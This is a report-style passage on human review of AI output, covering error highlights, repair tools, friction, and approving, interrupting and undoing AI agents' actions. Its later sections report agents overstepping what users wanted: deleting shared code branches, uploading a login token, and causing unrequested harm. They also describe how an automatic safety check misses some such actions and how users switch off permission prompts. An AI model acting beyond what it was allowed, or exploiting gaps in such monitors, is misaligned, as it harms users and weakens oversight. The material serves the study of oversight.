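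Serious harm from a note is rare, which makes it hard to study. If one in 3,000 edited notes harmed a patient and handwritten notes did so twice as often, a trial would need about 70,000 notes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Philadelphia researchers learned something useful from far fewer patients because they decided in advance to look for two specific consequences, late antibiotics and interrupted warfarin, and checked for them every month. A clinic that introduces AI drafts could, for example, count how many patients whose urgent messages got a routine reply needed emergency care within a week.

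## Making errors easier to find, repairs cheaper and acceptance slower

Translators, programmers and doctors let through some errors that they could have fixed. An organisation that finds the same problem in its own reviews can change its reviewers' screen to mark where errors are likely, make errors quicker to fix, or make it harder to accept an output unread. Each change has helped in some experiments, but each can also backfire.

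### Highlighting likely errors

Translation software can highlight possible errors so that post-editors know where to look. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this helps, using 42 professional translators. Twenty-four of them post-edited either Italian or Dutch translations of the same 64 English documents, which were social media posts and abstracts of medical papers. The other 18 prepared one set of highlights or judged the finished texts.

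The researchers grouped the 24 post-editors by speed, then randomly gave each person one of four screens. One screen had no highlights, and another highlighted the words that at least two of three earlier translators had changed, which is better information than software is likely to have. The other two had automatic highlights, one based on a program trained on errors that people had marked and the other on the translation system's own uncertainty about its wording. The researchers also planted 13 critical errors in the drafts, for example by removing a negation or swapping two numbers.

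| Source of highlights | Planted errors highlighted | Planted errors edited |
|---|---|---|
| No highlights | – | 44% |
| Earlier translators' changes | 65% | 63% |
| Program trained on marked errors | 62% | 60% |
| Translation system's uncertainty | 100% | 60% |

On average, translators with highlights edited about eight of the 13 errors, and those without highlights edited about six. The three similar gains are weaker evidence than they might seem, because only six people used each screen and all three gains were measured against the same six people without highlights. But van Tellingen and colleagues found an even larger gain in their own test with planted errors.

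Translators did not always correct highlighted errors. The highlights based on the system's uncertainty covered all 13 errors, but translators edited only 60% of them. Where the researchers had removed a negation, only two of the six translators who saw these highlights edited the error, compared with three of the six who saw no highlights. One likely reason is that most highlighted text seemed fine. Translators changed between a fifth and just over a third of it, so they may have learned to ignore highlights, as doctors learn to ignore alerts.

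The benefit was also less clear for ordinary errors. Other translators counted the errors left in a sample of the finished texts. In Italian, the highlights based on earlier translators' changes cut the average number from 98 to 44, but neither kind of automatic highlight reduced it. In Dutch, even the highlights based on earlier translators' changes didn't help.

No type of highlight made translators consistently faster. Sarti and colleagues timed the same translators with highlights and, in a later task, without them. With highlights, two-thirds of them were slower on medical texts, but two-thirds were faster on social media posts. The researchers suggest that translators stop to look up a highlighted medical term but can quickly fix a clumsy phrase in a post.

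Most translators said the highlights had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Some called them "more of an eye distraction". The results on the planted errors suggest the highlights did help, so an organisation should not rely on reviewers' opinions alone when deciding whether to keep them.

### What happens to text without highlights

Highlighting likely errors also shows reviewers where errors are unlikely, so they may read the unmarked text less carefully. Sarti and colleagues' data give mixed evidence for this. Dutch translators with highlights changed 5–11% of the unmarked text, depending on the type of text and highlight, while those without highlights changed 8–17% of the same passages. The pattern was reversed in Italian, where translators changed 5–18% with highlights and 2–7% without.

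The researchers suggest that cultural differences may play a part, but the contrast could also come from the three people in each language who had no highlights. They changed 14% of the whole text in Dutch and 5% in Italian, whereas the groups with highlights were much closer, at 9–11% in Dutch and 12–16% in Italian. It is also unclear whether a drop in editing means that people are reading less carefully or making fewer needless changes.

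The planted errors test this more directly. The program trained on marked errors did not highlight three of the 13 in either language. Translators who used its highlights edited those three errors 36% of the time on average, compared with 39% for translators without highlights. This shows no clear loss of attention, but three errors and six people per group are too few to rule one out. Levy and colleagues' study is more reason for concern, because clinicians labelled fewer of the remaining terms once the system had filled in labels for others.

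Highlights can still be worthwhile if people read the rest less carefully. Let $h$ be the share of errors that the highlights cover, $a$ the share of highlighted errors that reviewers correct, and $b$ the share of other errors that they correct. If they would correct a share $b_0$ without any highlights, then highlights reduce the number of missed errors when

$$h \cdot a + (1-h) \cdot b > b_0$$

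Suppose careful reviewers correct 70% of errors when nothing is highlighted. If highlights cover 62% of the errors, and reviewers correct 90% of those, they will correct more errors overall as long as they still correct more than about 37% of the errors that aren't highlighted.

If automatic checks flag more of the errors, reviewers could do well without reading the unflagged text. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies, such as who may see a patient's record, into rules a computer can apply. Automatic checks flagged 75 of 714 sentences for human review, and these contained 26 of the 31 errors (84%). Reviewers who corrected 90% of the errors in those sentences would fix about 75% of all errors while reading about a tenth of the text. They would miss the five errors in the sentences they didn't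 read.

This trade-off may not be worthwhile if the highlights miss the most harmful errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that AI models used to check clinical notes are poor at detecting omissions. The researchers tried five kinds of fix, including rewording the prompt and taking several votes, but none made the models good enough. A doctor who relied on such a model's highlights could remove every false statement from a note and still sign it without noticing that it omits the patient's chest pain.

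Highlights on AI-written code have similar limits. Sarti and colleagues cite earlier work on code review and translation as a sign that too much information on the screen can overload people. The AI system's uncertainty may also be a poor guide to where the errors are. It can be high for a variable's name, which rarely matters, and low for a line that wrongly gives a discount on an order of exactly €100. Marking the lines that no automated test has run may be more useful to reviewers.

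An organisation can test its highlights by planting errors in both highlighted and unhighlighted passages and giving the same text to two groups of reviewers, only one of which sees the highlights. If that group catches fewer of the errors in unhighlighted passages, the organisation can use the formula to work out whether the gain in highlighted passages makes up for the loss.

### Editing, choosing, crossing out and asking again

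Reviewers usually repair an AI error by editing the output directly. This is quick for a wrong digit but slow when one mistake affects several parts of a record, or when the software requires an exact entry from a database. With a meal record, for example, the reviewer may know that the vegetables had oil on them but not which of the database's squash entries to pick.

In *Toward Low-Burden Image-Based Dietary Assessment Through Human-AI Collaborative Correction*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of correcting food records like those that AI systems produce from photos of meals. In the MyFitnessPal app, the 30 participants searched for the right food and adjusted the amount by hand. In the researchers' own app, they said or typed what was wrong, or picked from suggested corrections, and an AI system produced a new record.

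| Five meals with each method | Search and edit | Ask for a new record |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 318 seconds | 251 seconds |
| Average number of clicks | 44 | 21 |
| Median workload rating, out of 100 | 55 | 36 |
| Average error in energy | 103 kcal | 72 kcal |

Of the 30 people, 27 preferred asking for a new record. The errors in protein, carbohydrate and fat did not differ significantly between the methods. Asking for a new record halved the clicks but reduced the time by only a fifth, probably because people had to wait for the new record and check it.

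Some of these gains may have other causes. Everyone used MyFitnessPal first, so they had more practice by the time they used the other app, and the two apps estimated nutrients with different systems. Participants also had a card listing the ingredients and preparation of each meal, so the study measured how well they corrected errors, not whether they would have noticed them.

The researchers' app suggested corrections. AI models looked for foods that might have been mixed up or left out of the record, as well as added fats and wrong portions, and users selected whatever applied. Of the 30 participants, 22 rated the suggestions as helpful. Picking from a list takes less effort than typing, and a reviewer may see something on the list that they had not considered. But people do worse when the right answer is missing from the list, as clinicians did in Levy and colleagues' study. A list should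 therefore always come with a search box or a "none of these" option.

Reviewers can also cross out the wrong words and let the machine replace them. *QuickEdit* (Grangier and Auli, 2017) presents a system that rewrites a translation without the crossed-out words. The rewritten sentences were much closer to a known good translation than the first drafts. However, in this test a program, rather than a person, crossed out every word that was not in the good translation, so the system had more reliable guidance than a real editor would give.

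Crossing out a wrong word prevents that mistake, but the replacement can also be wrong. One German sentence described investors who did not let the US government's inability to pay unsettle them. The first English draft had them "being obscured" by it, and the rewritten version had them "being insane". Today's models would rarely make such an obvious mistake, but they may replace a wrong word with one that is equally wrong and harder to notice.

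People seem to choose sensibly between editing and asking for a new version when they can do either. In *OmniScribble*, Trinh, To and Le (2026) had eight people turn drawings into animations with an AI system that proposed which lines belonged to each object, and then how each object should move. Participants could accept each proposal, edit it or ask for a new one. They accepted 27 of the 32 proposals at once, edited two by hand and asked for new versions of three. Two of those three still needed editing by hand.

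Participants fixed small problems by hand, such as a line assigned to the wrong object. This also avoided the risk that a new version would spoil the parts they liked. They asked for a new version when the change was easy to describe but tedious to draw, such as reversing the direction of a movement. They also accepted some flawed proposals because a better one did not seem worth the wait. A caseworker might make the same choice about a benefits claim, where a flaw would matter much more than in an animation.

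Pausing after each step let participants fix a wrongly grouped object before the system planned any movement for it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a similar result from data analysis, where people were better able to check and steer an AI system's work when they could edit its intermediate goals and assumptions. A reviewer of a long report might approve the list of sources and the main figures before the AI system writes the text.

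### A repair by AI needs its own check

As with code, an AI system's quick repair may itself be wrong. In *Say it or AI it*, Li, Guilmet and colleagues (2025) measured both correction time and remaining errors. Sixteen people wearing virtual-reality headsets corrected speech recognition errors in sentences without using a keyboard. They selected the wrong words by looking at them, then either spoke the correct words or asked an AI model to work them out. In another round, they could switch freely between the two methods.

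| | AI only | Voice only | Choice of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per sentence, one error | 17.9 seconds | 34.9 seconds | 24.3 seconds |
| Time per sentence, two to four errors | 25.7 seconds | 33.8 seconds | 39.5 seconds |
| Word error rate after correction, two to four errors | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The word error rate is the number of word changes a sentence still needs, divided by the number of words in the correct sentence. In sentences with several errors, correcting by AI took the least time but left more than twice as many mistakes as correcting by voice. People who had only the AI may have given up on sentences it kept getting wrong. People who could choose between the two took the longest and left the fewest errors. They used only the AI in 62% of the sentences with several errors, and when they switched to voice, they had usually tried the AI about twice first.

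Current models would probably leave fewer mistakes than the fairly small one Li and colleagues used, but they still fail at some repairs. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), researchers planted errors in AI answers and asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to improve them. The model fixed 81.7% of the errors with no feedback and 90.9% when a user's message pointed out the problem without giving the right answer. At that rate, a reviewer who reports errors and accepts the new versions unread will leave about one in eleven errors in place, although the log will list them all as dealt with.

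A new version can also change things that were right. Liu and colleagues give the example of a user who changes 183 grams of whole milk to almond milk. The energy and nutrients should change but the amount should not, and the user has to check both. Their app lets users compare the new record with the original before accepting it.

This check can take up all the time that a quick repair saves. Suppose one field in a record of 20 is wrong. Correcting it by hand takes 40 seconds and leaves the other 19 fields as they were. Asking an AI system for a new record takes 10 seconds, but any field may be different, and checking all 20 at 5 seconds each takes another 100 seconds. The reviewer therefore spends 110 seconds instead of 40, or skips the check. If the screen marks the fields that changed, and there are three, the check takes 15 seconds and the whole repair takes 25.

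When an AI system revises its output, ordinary software should find the changes by comparing the two versions, because the AI system's own account of what it changed may be wrong. Highlighted changes helped the eye surgeons in Sharma and colleagues' study notice the AI's mistakes. Trinh and colleagues propose letting users lock the parts they have approved, so that a new version cannot alter them. Reviewers then need to check only the unlocked parts.

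### Highlights as speed bumps

Easier checks and repairs may not be enough for reviewers who are used to accepting output without reading it, so some designers try to slow those reviewers down.

*Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (2024), by Chakraborty, Accenture's chief responsible AI officer, describes a test of what the consulting firm and MIT researchers called "friction" on 140 of the firm's research staff. Staff had 70 hours to write summaries of two companies, using as much of a text from ChatGPT as they liked. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* reports the results and describes the highlights used in the text. Orange marked statements that might be false, and purple marked terms that were probably right because they matched the prompt and outside sources. A blue list below the text showed items from the prompt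 that were missing from the output.

One group saw no highlights, another saw orange and blue, and the last saw all three colours. Staff without highlights missed more errors than those with them, by 31% on the first summary and 10% on the second. The differences were larger for omissions:

| | No highlights | Orange and blue | All three colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions noticed | 17% | 54% | 48% |
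| Extra time, first summary | – | not significant | 43% |
| Extra time, second summary | – | not significant | 61% |

The highlights may have helped by making errors easier to find. This explanation fits the results at least as well as the researchers' conclusion that a moderate amount of friction works best. The orange and blue highlights showed people where to look. Adding purple highlights gave people more to read and slowed them down considerably, but did not help them notice more omissions. The experiment is therefore good evidence for marking likely errors, but weak evidence for slowing people down.

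The gain on omissions was possible because the prompt listed what each summary should contain. Organisations can do the same wherever they know the required items in advance, as they can for discharge notes. A list cannot cover the unexpected details that mattered in a particular conversation.

People had helped to prepare these highlights for a tool that did not yet exist, so real software may do less well. The researchers also planted some errors without highlighting them, but the published accounts don't separately report how often each group caught these errors. It is therefore unclear whether people neglected the unmarked text. Accenture had an interest in a good outcome because it had developed the tool.

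After the experiment, all three groups gave similar answers when asked whether they had become more aware of the kinds of errors to look for. In *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, Stackpole quotes an MIT researcher who sees this as a sign of overconfidence. A simpler explanation is that people who followed the highlights may have answered accurately, because they had little need to learn what kinds of errors AI makes.

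### Making people think before they accept

The Accenture staff were free to write their own summaries, but their final versions were 60–80% identical to ChatGPT's text. Once people have seen an answer, they tend to build on it. "Cognitive forcing" screen designs try to interrupt this, for example by hiding the AI's answer until reviewers have entered their own.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing reduced people's reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did. But they also found a trade-off between how well people performed with a design and how much they liked and trusted it. People with a high "need for cognition", who enjoy thinking hard, benefited most, so the reviewers least inclined to check may gain the least.

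Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatry. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. *Who Does What*, an overview of the roles people give to language models in decisions, mentions work suggesting that forcing can even worsen automation bias.

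In another experiment that *AI Watchdog* cites, people saw only part of the AI's solution and had to work out the rest. They relied on wrong answers less than people who saw no explanation, but more than people who saw the complete solution. Making people think harder seems to help less than giving them something they can verify. This agrees with the maze experiments, in which people caught more errors when the explanation was easy to check.

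Cognitive forcing also cannot give reviewers knowledge they lack. Many people in the emissions experiment did not recognise when a figure broke the rules shown at the foot of the screen. If they had been forced to enter their own figure first, many would probably have entered one that broke the same rules.

The other drawback is that a reviewer who has to answer before seeing the AI's answer does the whole task unaided, which loses most of the time the AI could save. Even short delays add up. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and a ten-second pause before every decision leads reviewers to catch an additional 10% of the errors. They catch five more errors but spend an extra 2 hours and 47 minutes, or about 33 minutes per additional error.

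The pause is far more efficient if it applies only to suspicious outputs. If automatic checks worked as well as those for the access policies, they would flag about 105 of the 1,000 outputs, containing 42 of the errors. Pausing on those would take about 18 minutes and catch about four more errors, or roughly four minutes per extra error caught. The organisation can also choose which outputs to pause on by how much harm an error would do. Accenture takes this approach to its own AI projects, according to Stackpole. Project owners answer four questions about risk, and only the riskier projects go through extra steps.

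The delay should apply only to accepting output, so that reviewers can report an error without waiting. In the Philadelphia hospitals, doctors who had good reason to overrule the hard stop had to wait.

### Which change to try first

Making errors easier to find is usually a sensible first step, since saving a few seconds on every check can help more than saving a minute on each repair. The simplest improvement is to show the source next to the output and link each figure or claim to the place it came from. Highlights can be added next if tests with planted errors show that reviewers find more errors overall, counting both marked and unmarked text.

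Repairs are the next thing to improve, or the first if reviewers already notice errors but leave them in. A manager can check for this by asking a few reviewers about outputs they accepted despite doubts. If they usually say a change was not worth the trouble, better highlights will not help. Reviewers should instead get a faster way to make changes and a screen that shows exactly what an AI repair altered. They should always be able to edit by hand too.

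Organisations should slow acceptance last, because it takes reviewers' time and has the least consistent evidence behind it. If errors are still hard to recognise, a delay will not help reviewers catch them. An organisation that tries a delay should start with the outputs where a missed error would do the most harm, and randomly assign some reviewers to work without it. It should remove the delay if, after a few weeks, the reviewers who have it do not catch more planted errors than those who don't.

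## Approving, interrupting and undoing the actions of AI agents

A doctor can correct an AI-drafted reply before sending it, but an AI agent's actions take effect straight away. If an agent has deleted a folder, emailed a customer or changed a live database, someone who reviews its work an hour later can only try to limit the damage.

Some actions also leave no trace in the finished product. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug, and the agent copies a password into a message to an outside service while doing so. If the fix is correct, a colleague who reviews every line of it will find nothing wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, gives examples from the AI company's internal log of agents' mistakes. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code store. Another uploaded an engineer's login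 token to an internal computing cluster. Reviewers would not have found either mistake by comparing the old and new code.

### Four chances to correct an agent

In another of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A person could correct this mistake at four points.

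The agent could first present a plan. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a "Plan Mode" in the company's coding agent, Claude Code, which lets the user read, edit and approve the whole plan before the agent acts. The user can then correct the plan in one sentence ("only the ones on my computer"), but will see the need to only if the plan mentions the server.

The agent could also show a permission prompt, which lets the user approve an action before the agent takes it. The prompt shows the exact command, but the user has to understand the command to object to it, and they may already have seen dozens of others that day.

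A user who is watching the agent can interrupt it while it is still comparing branches, but a deletion may take less than a second, which leaves little time to stop it.

Finally, the user can undo the deletion if a copy of the branches exists and someone notices that they are gone, so someone has to look for mistakes afterwards. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) lists such auditing as one of three key practices for overseeing agents, along with real-time monitoring and steering.

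### Users approve nearly every prompt

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. In March, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. In August, its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Anthropic does not explain the difference, which could come from a change in who uses the product or in how the company counts prompts.

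A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands, which is more than real users approve.

Many users avoid the permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* describes how its writer often did not understand what Claude Code was trying to do or why, grew annoyed at repeatedly approving commands, and began giving blanket permission for many common ones.

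If people check only when it seems worth the effort, we would expect users to stop reading approval prompts, since an unfamiliar command takes effort to understand and is nearly always harmless. Once users stop reading the prompts, seeing them no longer helps.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic used seeded errors to test whether people read permission prompts. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in a study environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

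Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. Testers stopped about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. An automatic check, in which an AI model judges each command, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the check let through.

Anthropic published these results to justify a product change. Since 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans have run by default in "auto mode", in which the automatic check replaces most permission prompts. The company gains if customers let its agents work for longer without interruption. It also compared the check with testers who had little reason to be careful, because they were not working on their own code and would not have had to explain a deleted database to anyone. An engineer in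 charge of a live system might do much better.

The drop from 17% to 5% may be due to fatigue, or to differences in who saw the dangerous command late in a session. Only testers who got through many prompts could see it then, and they may have been the fastest clickers, who would have missed it early on too. Anthropic also did not publish how often testers rejected harmless commands, so we cannot tell whether those who missed the dangerous command failed to recognise the danger or were reluctant to object.

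The company's other comparison uses real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

In March, Anthropic tested the automatic check on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the check let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Users know what they agreed to, which gives them an advantage over the check, but the August test could not measure this advantage because the testers had no projects of their own. Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action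 by hand.

### Why plans are easier to correct

Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they saw, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That may well be true, but plans may also need changing more often than single commands do.

Plans are easier to check. They are in ordinary language, so users can compare them with what they want without knowing what each command does. Users also see one plan instead of dozens of prompts, and if they object, there is no finished work to throw away.

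Before an agent does any work, its plan can also reveal the kind of mistake that developers most often step in to correct. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, the survey of 203 developers, 65% said they intervened because an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% because it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. The agent chooses many of its commands after writing the plan, so approving the plan is a poor substitute for checking the few commands that could do serious damage.

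### Careful about code, less careful about actions

The survey, which ran in August and September 2026, also asked how often developers approved seven types of action without close review. These included running destructive commands, reading secret files and connecting to outside services. 64% of developers often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

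Developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Of these developers, 70% often did so for at least one type of action, compared with 43% of those who were not aware of a problem. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions, but the link remained when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

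These figures are self-reported, and it can be sensible to approve a familiar, harmless action at a glance, so the 61% is not an undercorrection rate. It is more worrying that 21% of developers often let agents read secret or otherwise sensitive files without close review.

Developers who inspected code diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands or the reading of secret files without checking closely. The researchers suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. A permission prompt could do the same by showing what an action will change. For example, it could list the 14 branches that a command would delete and show that 11 exist only on the server. The researchers recommend such previews, but nobody has yet shown that they lead to better decisions.

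Half of the developers agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

In the same survey, 175 developers gave usable answers about what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy. Two-thirds wanted agents to be more reliable, and 59% asked for at least one of three other things: agents that work within set permissions (bounded), show what they are doing and why (observable), or let people limit or undo the damage (reversible). Of these three, reversibility came up least often, in 19% of answers. Developers could make agents more observable now by keeping records of their actions, but only 20% of those surveyed logged or audited them.

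### Interrupting an agent at work

A user can let an agent run and stop it if something looks wrong, instead of answering approval prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users do this more as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

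Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. It concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would slow work without necessarily making it safer. The August test supports the company's doubts about approving each action, though it does not show that watching works better.

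The interruption figures also don't show that experienced users catch a larger share of mistakes. These users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. An agent that runs without approval also has more chances to make a mistake that someone then has to stop. Many interruptions have nothing to do with preventing harm. Of all interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical information or corrections, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user had enough help to carry on alone.

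An interruption also has to come in time. Suppose a user looks at the agent's work every 15 minutes and always recognises a problem. If the agent spends 10 minutes rewriting the wrong files, the chance that the user looks during those 10 minutes is

$$\frac{10}{15} \approx 67\%$$

If the agent instead runs a delete command that takes one second, the chance is 1 in 900. Interrupting is therefore useful when work gradually goes off course, but offers little protection against a single harmful command. Interrupting becomes even harder when an agent hands parts of the job to other agents working at the same time, because the person overseeing them no longer has one sequence of actions to follow.

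Agents can also stop on their own to ask for clarification. Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. The user then doesn't have to notice the problem, provided that the agent asks at the right moment, and Anthropic warns that it may not. In the survey, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check when instructions were ambiguous.

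### How a correction key reduced missed targets

If people could easily undo an agent's actions, it would matter less that they approve so many without reading them. Psychologists have tested a simple form of undo in experiments where people search for rare objects, a task that resembles answering a long series of approval prompts for mostly harmless actions.

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 young adults to look for tools, such as hammers and saws, in pictures of up to 18 objects. Participants pressed one key if they saw a tool and another if they did not. Half of them could also press a third key during the next picture to reverse their previous answer. The table shows how many of the tools people missed.

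| Share of pictures with a tool | No correction key | With the key, before corrections | With the key, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

When tools were rare, people used the correction key to fix nearly two-thirds of their misses. After pressing the "no tool" key hundreds of times, they often pressed it again before they could act on what they had just seen. They rarely misused the correction key, since 94% of all corrections fixed a miss.

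An undo option could also make people careless, because they can reverse mistakes later, but Fleck and Mitroff found no sign of this. Before corrections, people with the undo key missed about as many tools as people without it, although ten people per group is too few to rule out a small effect.

### Slips and failures to notice

In a 2009 study by Van Wert and colleagues, people searching realistic images of baggage still missed many of the rare targets, even though they could correct their answers. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* (2015) reports that a correction option helps only marginally when the search is difficult.

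These findings are compatible if people miss targets for two different reasons. Sometimes they see the target but give the habitual answer anyway. They realise this almost at once, so a correction key helps. At other times they do not notice or recognise the target, so they have no reason to press the key. A hammer among toys and birds is easy to recognise, but a weapon at an odd angle under a laptop may not be.

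*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a review of 29 publications that include both experiments, describes habitual key presses as only one of several influences on how often people miss rare targets. It reports a consistent finding that rarity mainly raises people's threshold for reporting a target and has little effect on their ability to tell targets from other objects. Feedback can raise the threshold further, because people keep learning that they were right to say nothing was there. Someone who supervises an agent may get similar feedback each time they approve a command and nothing bad happens.

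We do not know how many testers in Anthropic's August test made slips, because Anthropic recorded only whether they approved the command. A company could measure slips by holding each approved command for five seconds with a "cancel" button showing. If people cancelled many of the seeded commands, a short delay would be an easy safeguard to add. Few cancellations would mean that the main problem was people not reading or understanding the prompts, and an undo button would not help.

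Users may catch more dangerous commands if an agent occasionally shows them fake ones and tells them when they have approved a fake. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) found that adding test targets to a search made people better at finding rare ones, apparently because they came to expect those targets more often. The fake commands should cover each kind of danger that matters, since the benefit seems to depend on how often people expect a specific target. Without such practice, people may hardly ever catch the rarest dangers. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, which analyzed millions of trials from a baggage-screening phone game, found that players were very poor at detecting items that almost never appeared.

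Undo can repair some mistakes that nobody noticed at first. For example, someone who needs a missing file will notice that it's gone, and can restore it if a copy still exists. But people may never discover that a password has leaked, or may discover it only after someone has used it.

### Actions that cannot be undone

No undo button can recall an email that a customer has already read. In February 2026, Anthropic analysed almost a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, and an AI model classified 0.8% of them as irreversible. That is a small share, but agents take many actions. If each action had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance that an agent would take at least one irreversible action in 200 would be

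$$1 - 0.992^{200} \approx 80\%$$

Whether an action can be undone often depends on preparation. If a company backs up its database every hour, deleting the wrong records loses at most an hour's changes, but without backups the loss may be permanent. Designers can have agents move files to a bin instead of deleting them, hold emails for a few minutes before sending, or work on a copy of the database. In auto mode, Claude Code can edit files inside a project without the automatic check, because programmers usually keep earlier versions of those files and can review the changes later.

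Undoing an action can also take a lot of work. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at step 10 of 40. If the user restores a copy from before that step, they also lose the 30 later steps, including the correct ones. People may therefore leave mistakes in place that they would fix if they could reverse them individually. Restoring the project's files also doesn't reverse effects elsewhere, such as messages the agent has sent.

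When an action cannot be made reversible, people have to catch mistakes before it happens, and they are more likely to do so if the agent asks about little else. Suppose eight of an agent's 1,000 actions are irreversible, and one of those eight is dangerous. One prompt in 1,000 is dangerous if the agent asks about every action, compared with one in eight if it asks only about the irreversible ones. Fleck and Mitroff's participants missed fewer tools when tools were more common, even without the correction key, so people may read prompts more carefully when there are fewer of them, as well as spending less time on them overall. Asking only about irreversible actions requires software that can recognise them.

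Some actions are so rarely justified that a single click should not be enough to approve them. The automatic check in Claude Code's auto mode never approves sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To do this, users have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. As with hard stops in prescribing software, the extra work makes sense only if the blocked action is nearly always wrong.

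For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves. But people who have clicked through hundreds of harmless approval prompts may click through an important one just as quickly. A prompt for an irreversible action should therefore look different from the others and state plainly what the user will not be able to recover.

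## Using limited human review when AI output keeps growing

When an agent asks its user about fewer actions, the user can give each one more attention. Teams that review letters, benefit claims or code also have to ration their attention, because an AI system can double its output in a week and the team usually can't increase its hours to match.

### One reviewer with 480 minutes

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs a day, of which 5% are wrong, and one reviewer has 480 minutes to deal with them. Checking an output takes 2 minutes and reveals 80% of errors, and repairing an error takes 6 minutes. If the reviewer takes the outputs in no particular order, each one takes an average of

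$$2 + 0.05 \times 0.8 \times 6 = 2.24 \text{ minutes}$$

The reviewer gets through about 214 outputs and fixes about 9 of the day's 50 errors. Nobody looks at the other 786 outputs.

Now suppose another AI system reads every output first and flags 80% of the errors, and 80% of its flags are correct. That gives 50 flags a day, 40 of them on real errors. The reviewer checks only the flagged outputs and fixes 32 errors in 292 minutes. The table also shows the results when output doubles.

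| | Checked | Errors fixed | Minutes used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 outputs, no flags | 214 outputs | 9 of 50 | 480 |
| 1,000 outputs, with flags | all 50 flags | 32 of 50 | 292 |
| 2,000 outputs, with flags | 82 of 100 flags | 53 of 100 | 480 |
| 2,000 outputs, with flags and 2-minute repairs | all 100 flags | 64 of 100 | 328 |

Flags change which cost holds the reviewer back. Let $q$ be the share of checked outputs that are wrong, $d$ the chance that a check reveals an error, $c$ the checking cost and $k$ the repair cost. The number of errors fixed per minute is

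$$\frac{q\,d}{c + q\,d\,k}$$

Without flags, $q$ is 0.05 and the reviewer spends 89% of the day checking. Halving the checking time would raise the number of fixes from about 9 to 15, while halving the repair time would add about half a fix. With flags, $q$ is 0.8 and repairs take two-thirds of the time. At 4,000 outputs a day, halving the checking time would then raise the number of fixes from 53 to 63, while halving the repair time would raise it to 78.

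Repair time limits how much better flags can help. Even if every flag were right and checks took no time, a reviewer who needs 6 minutes per repair could fix only 80 errors in an eight-hour day. A system that is wrong 5% of the time makes more than 80 errors a day once it produces over 1,600 outputs. An organisation that already has good flags will therefore gain most from faster repairs, for instance by letting reviewers correct the same mistake in many records at once.

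When output doubles and each repair still takes 6 minutes, 18 flagged outputs are left over each day. After 20 working days, more than 350 are waiting. The organisation must either hold them back or release them knowing that most are wrong.

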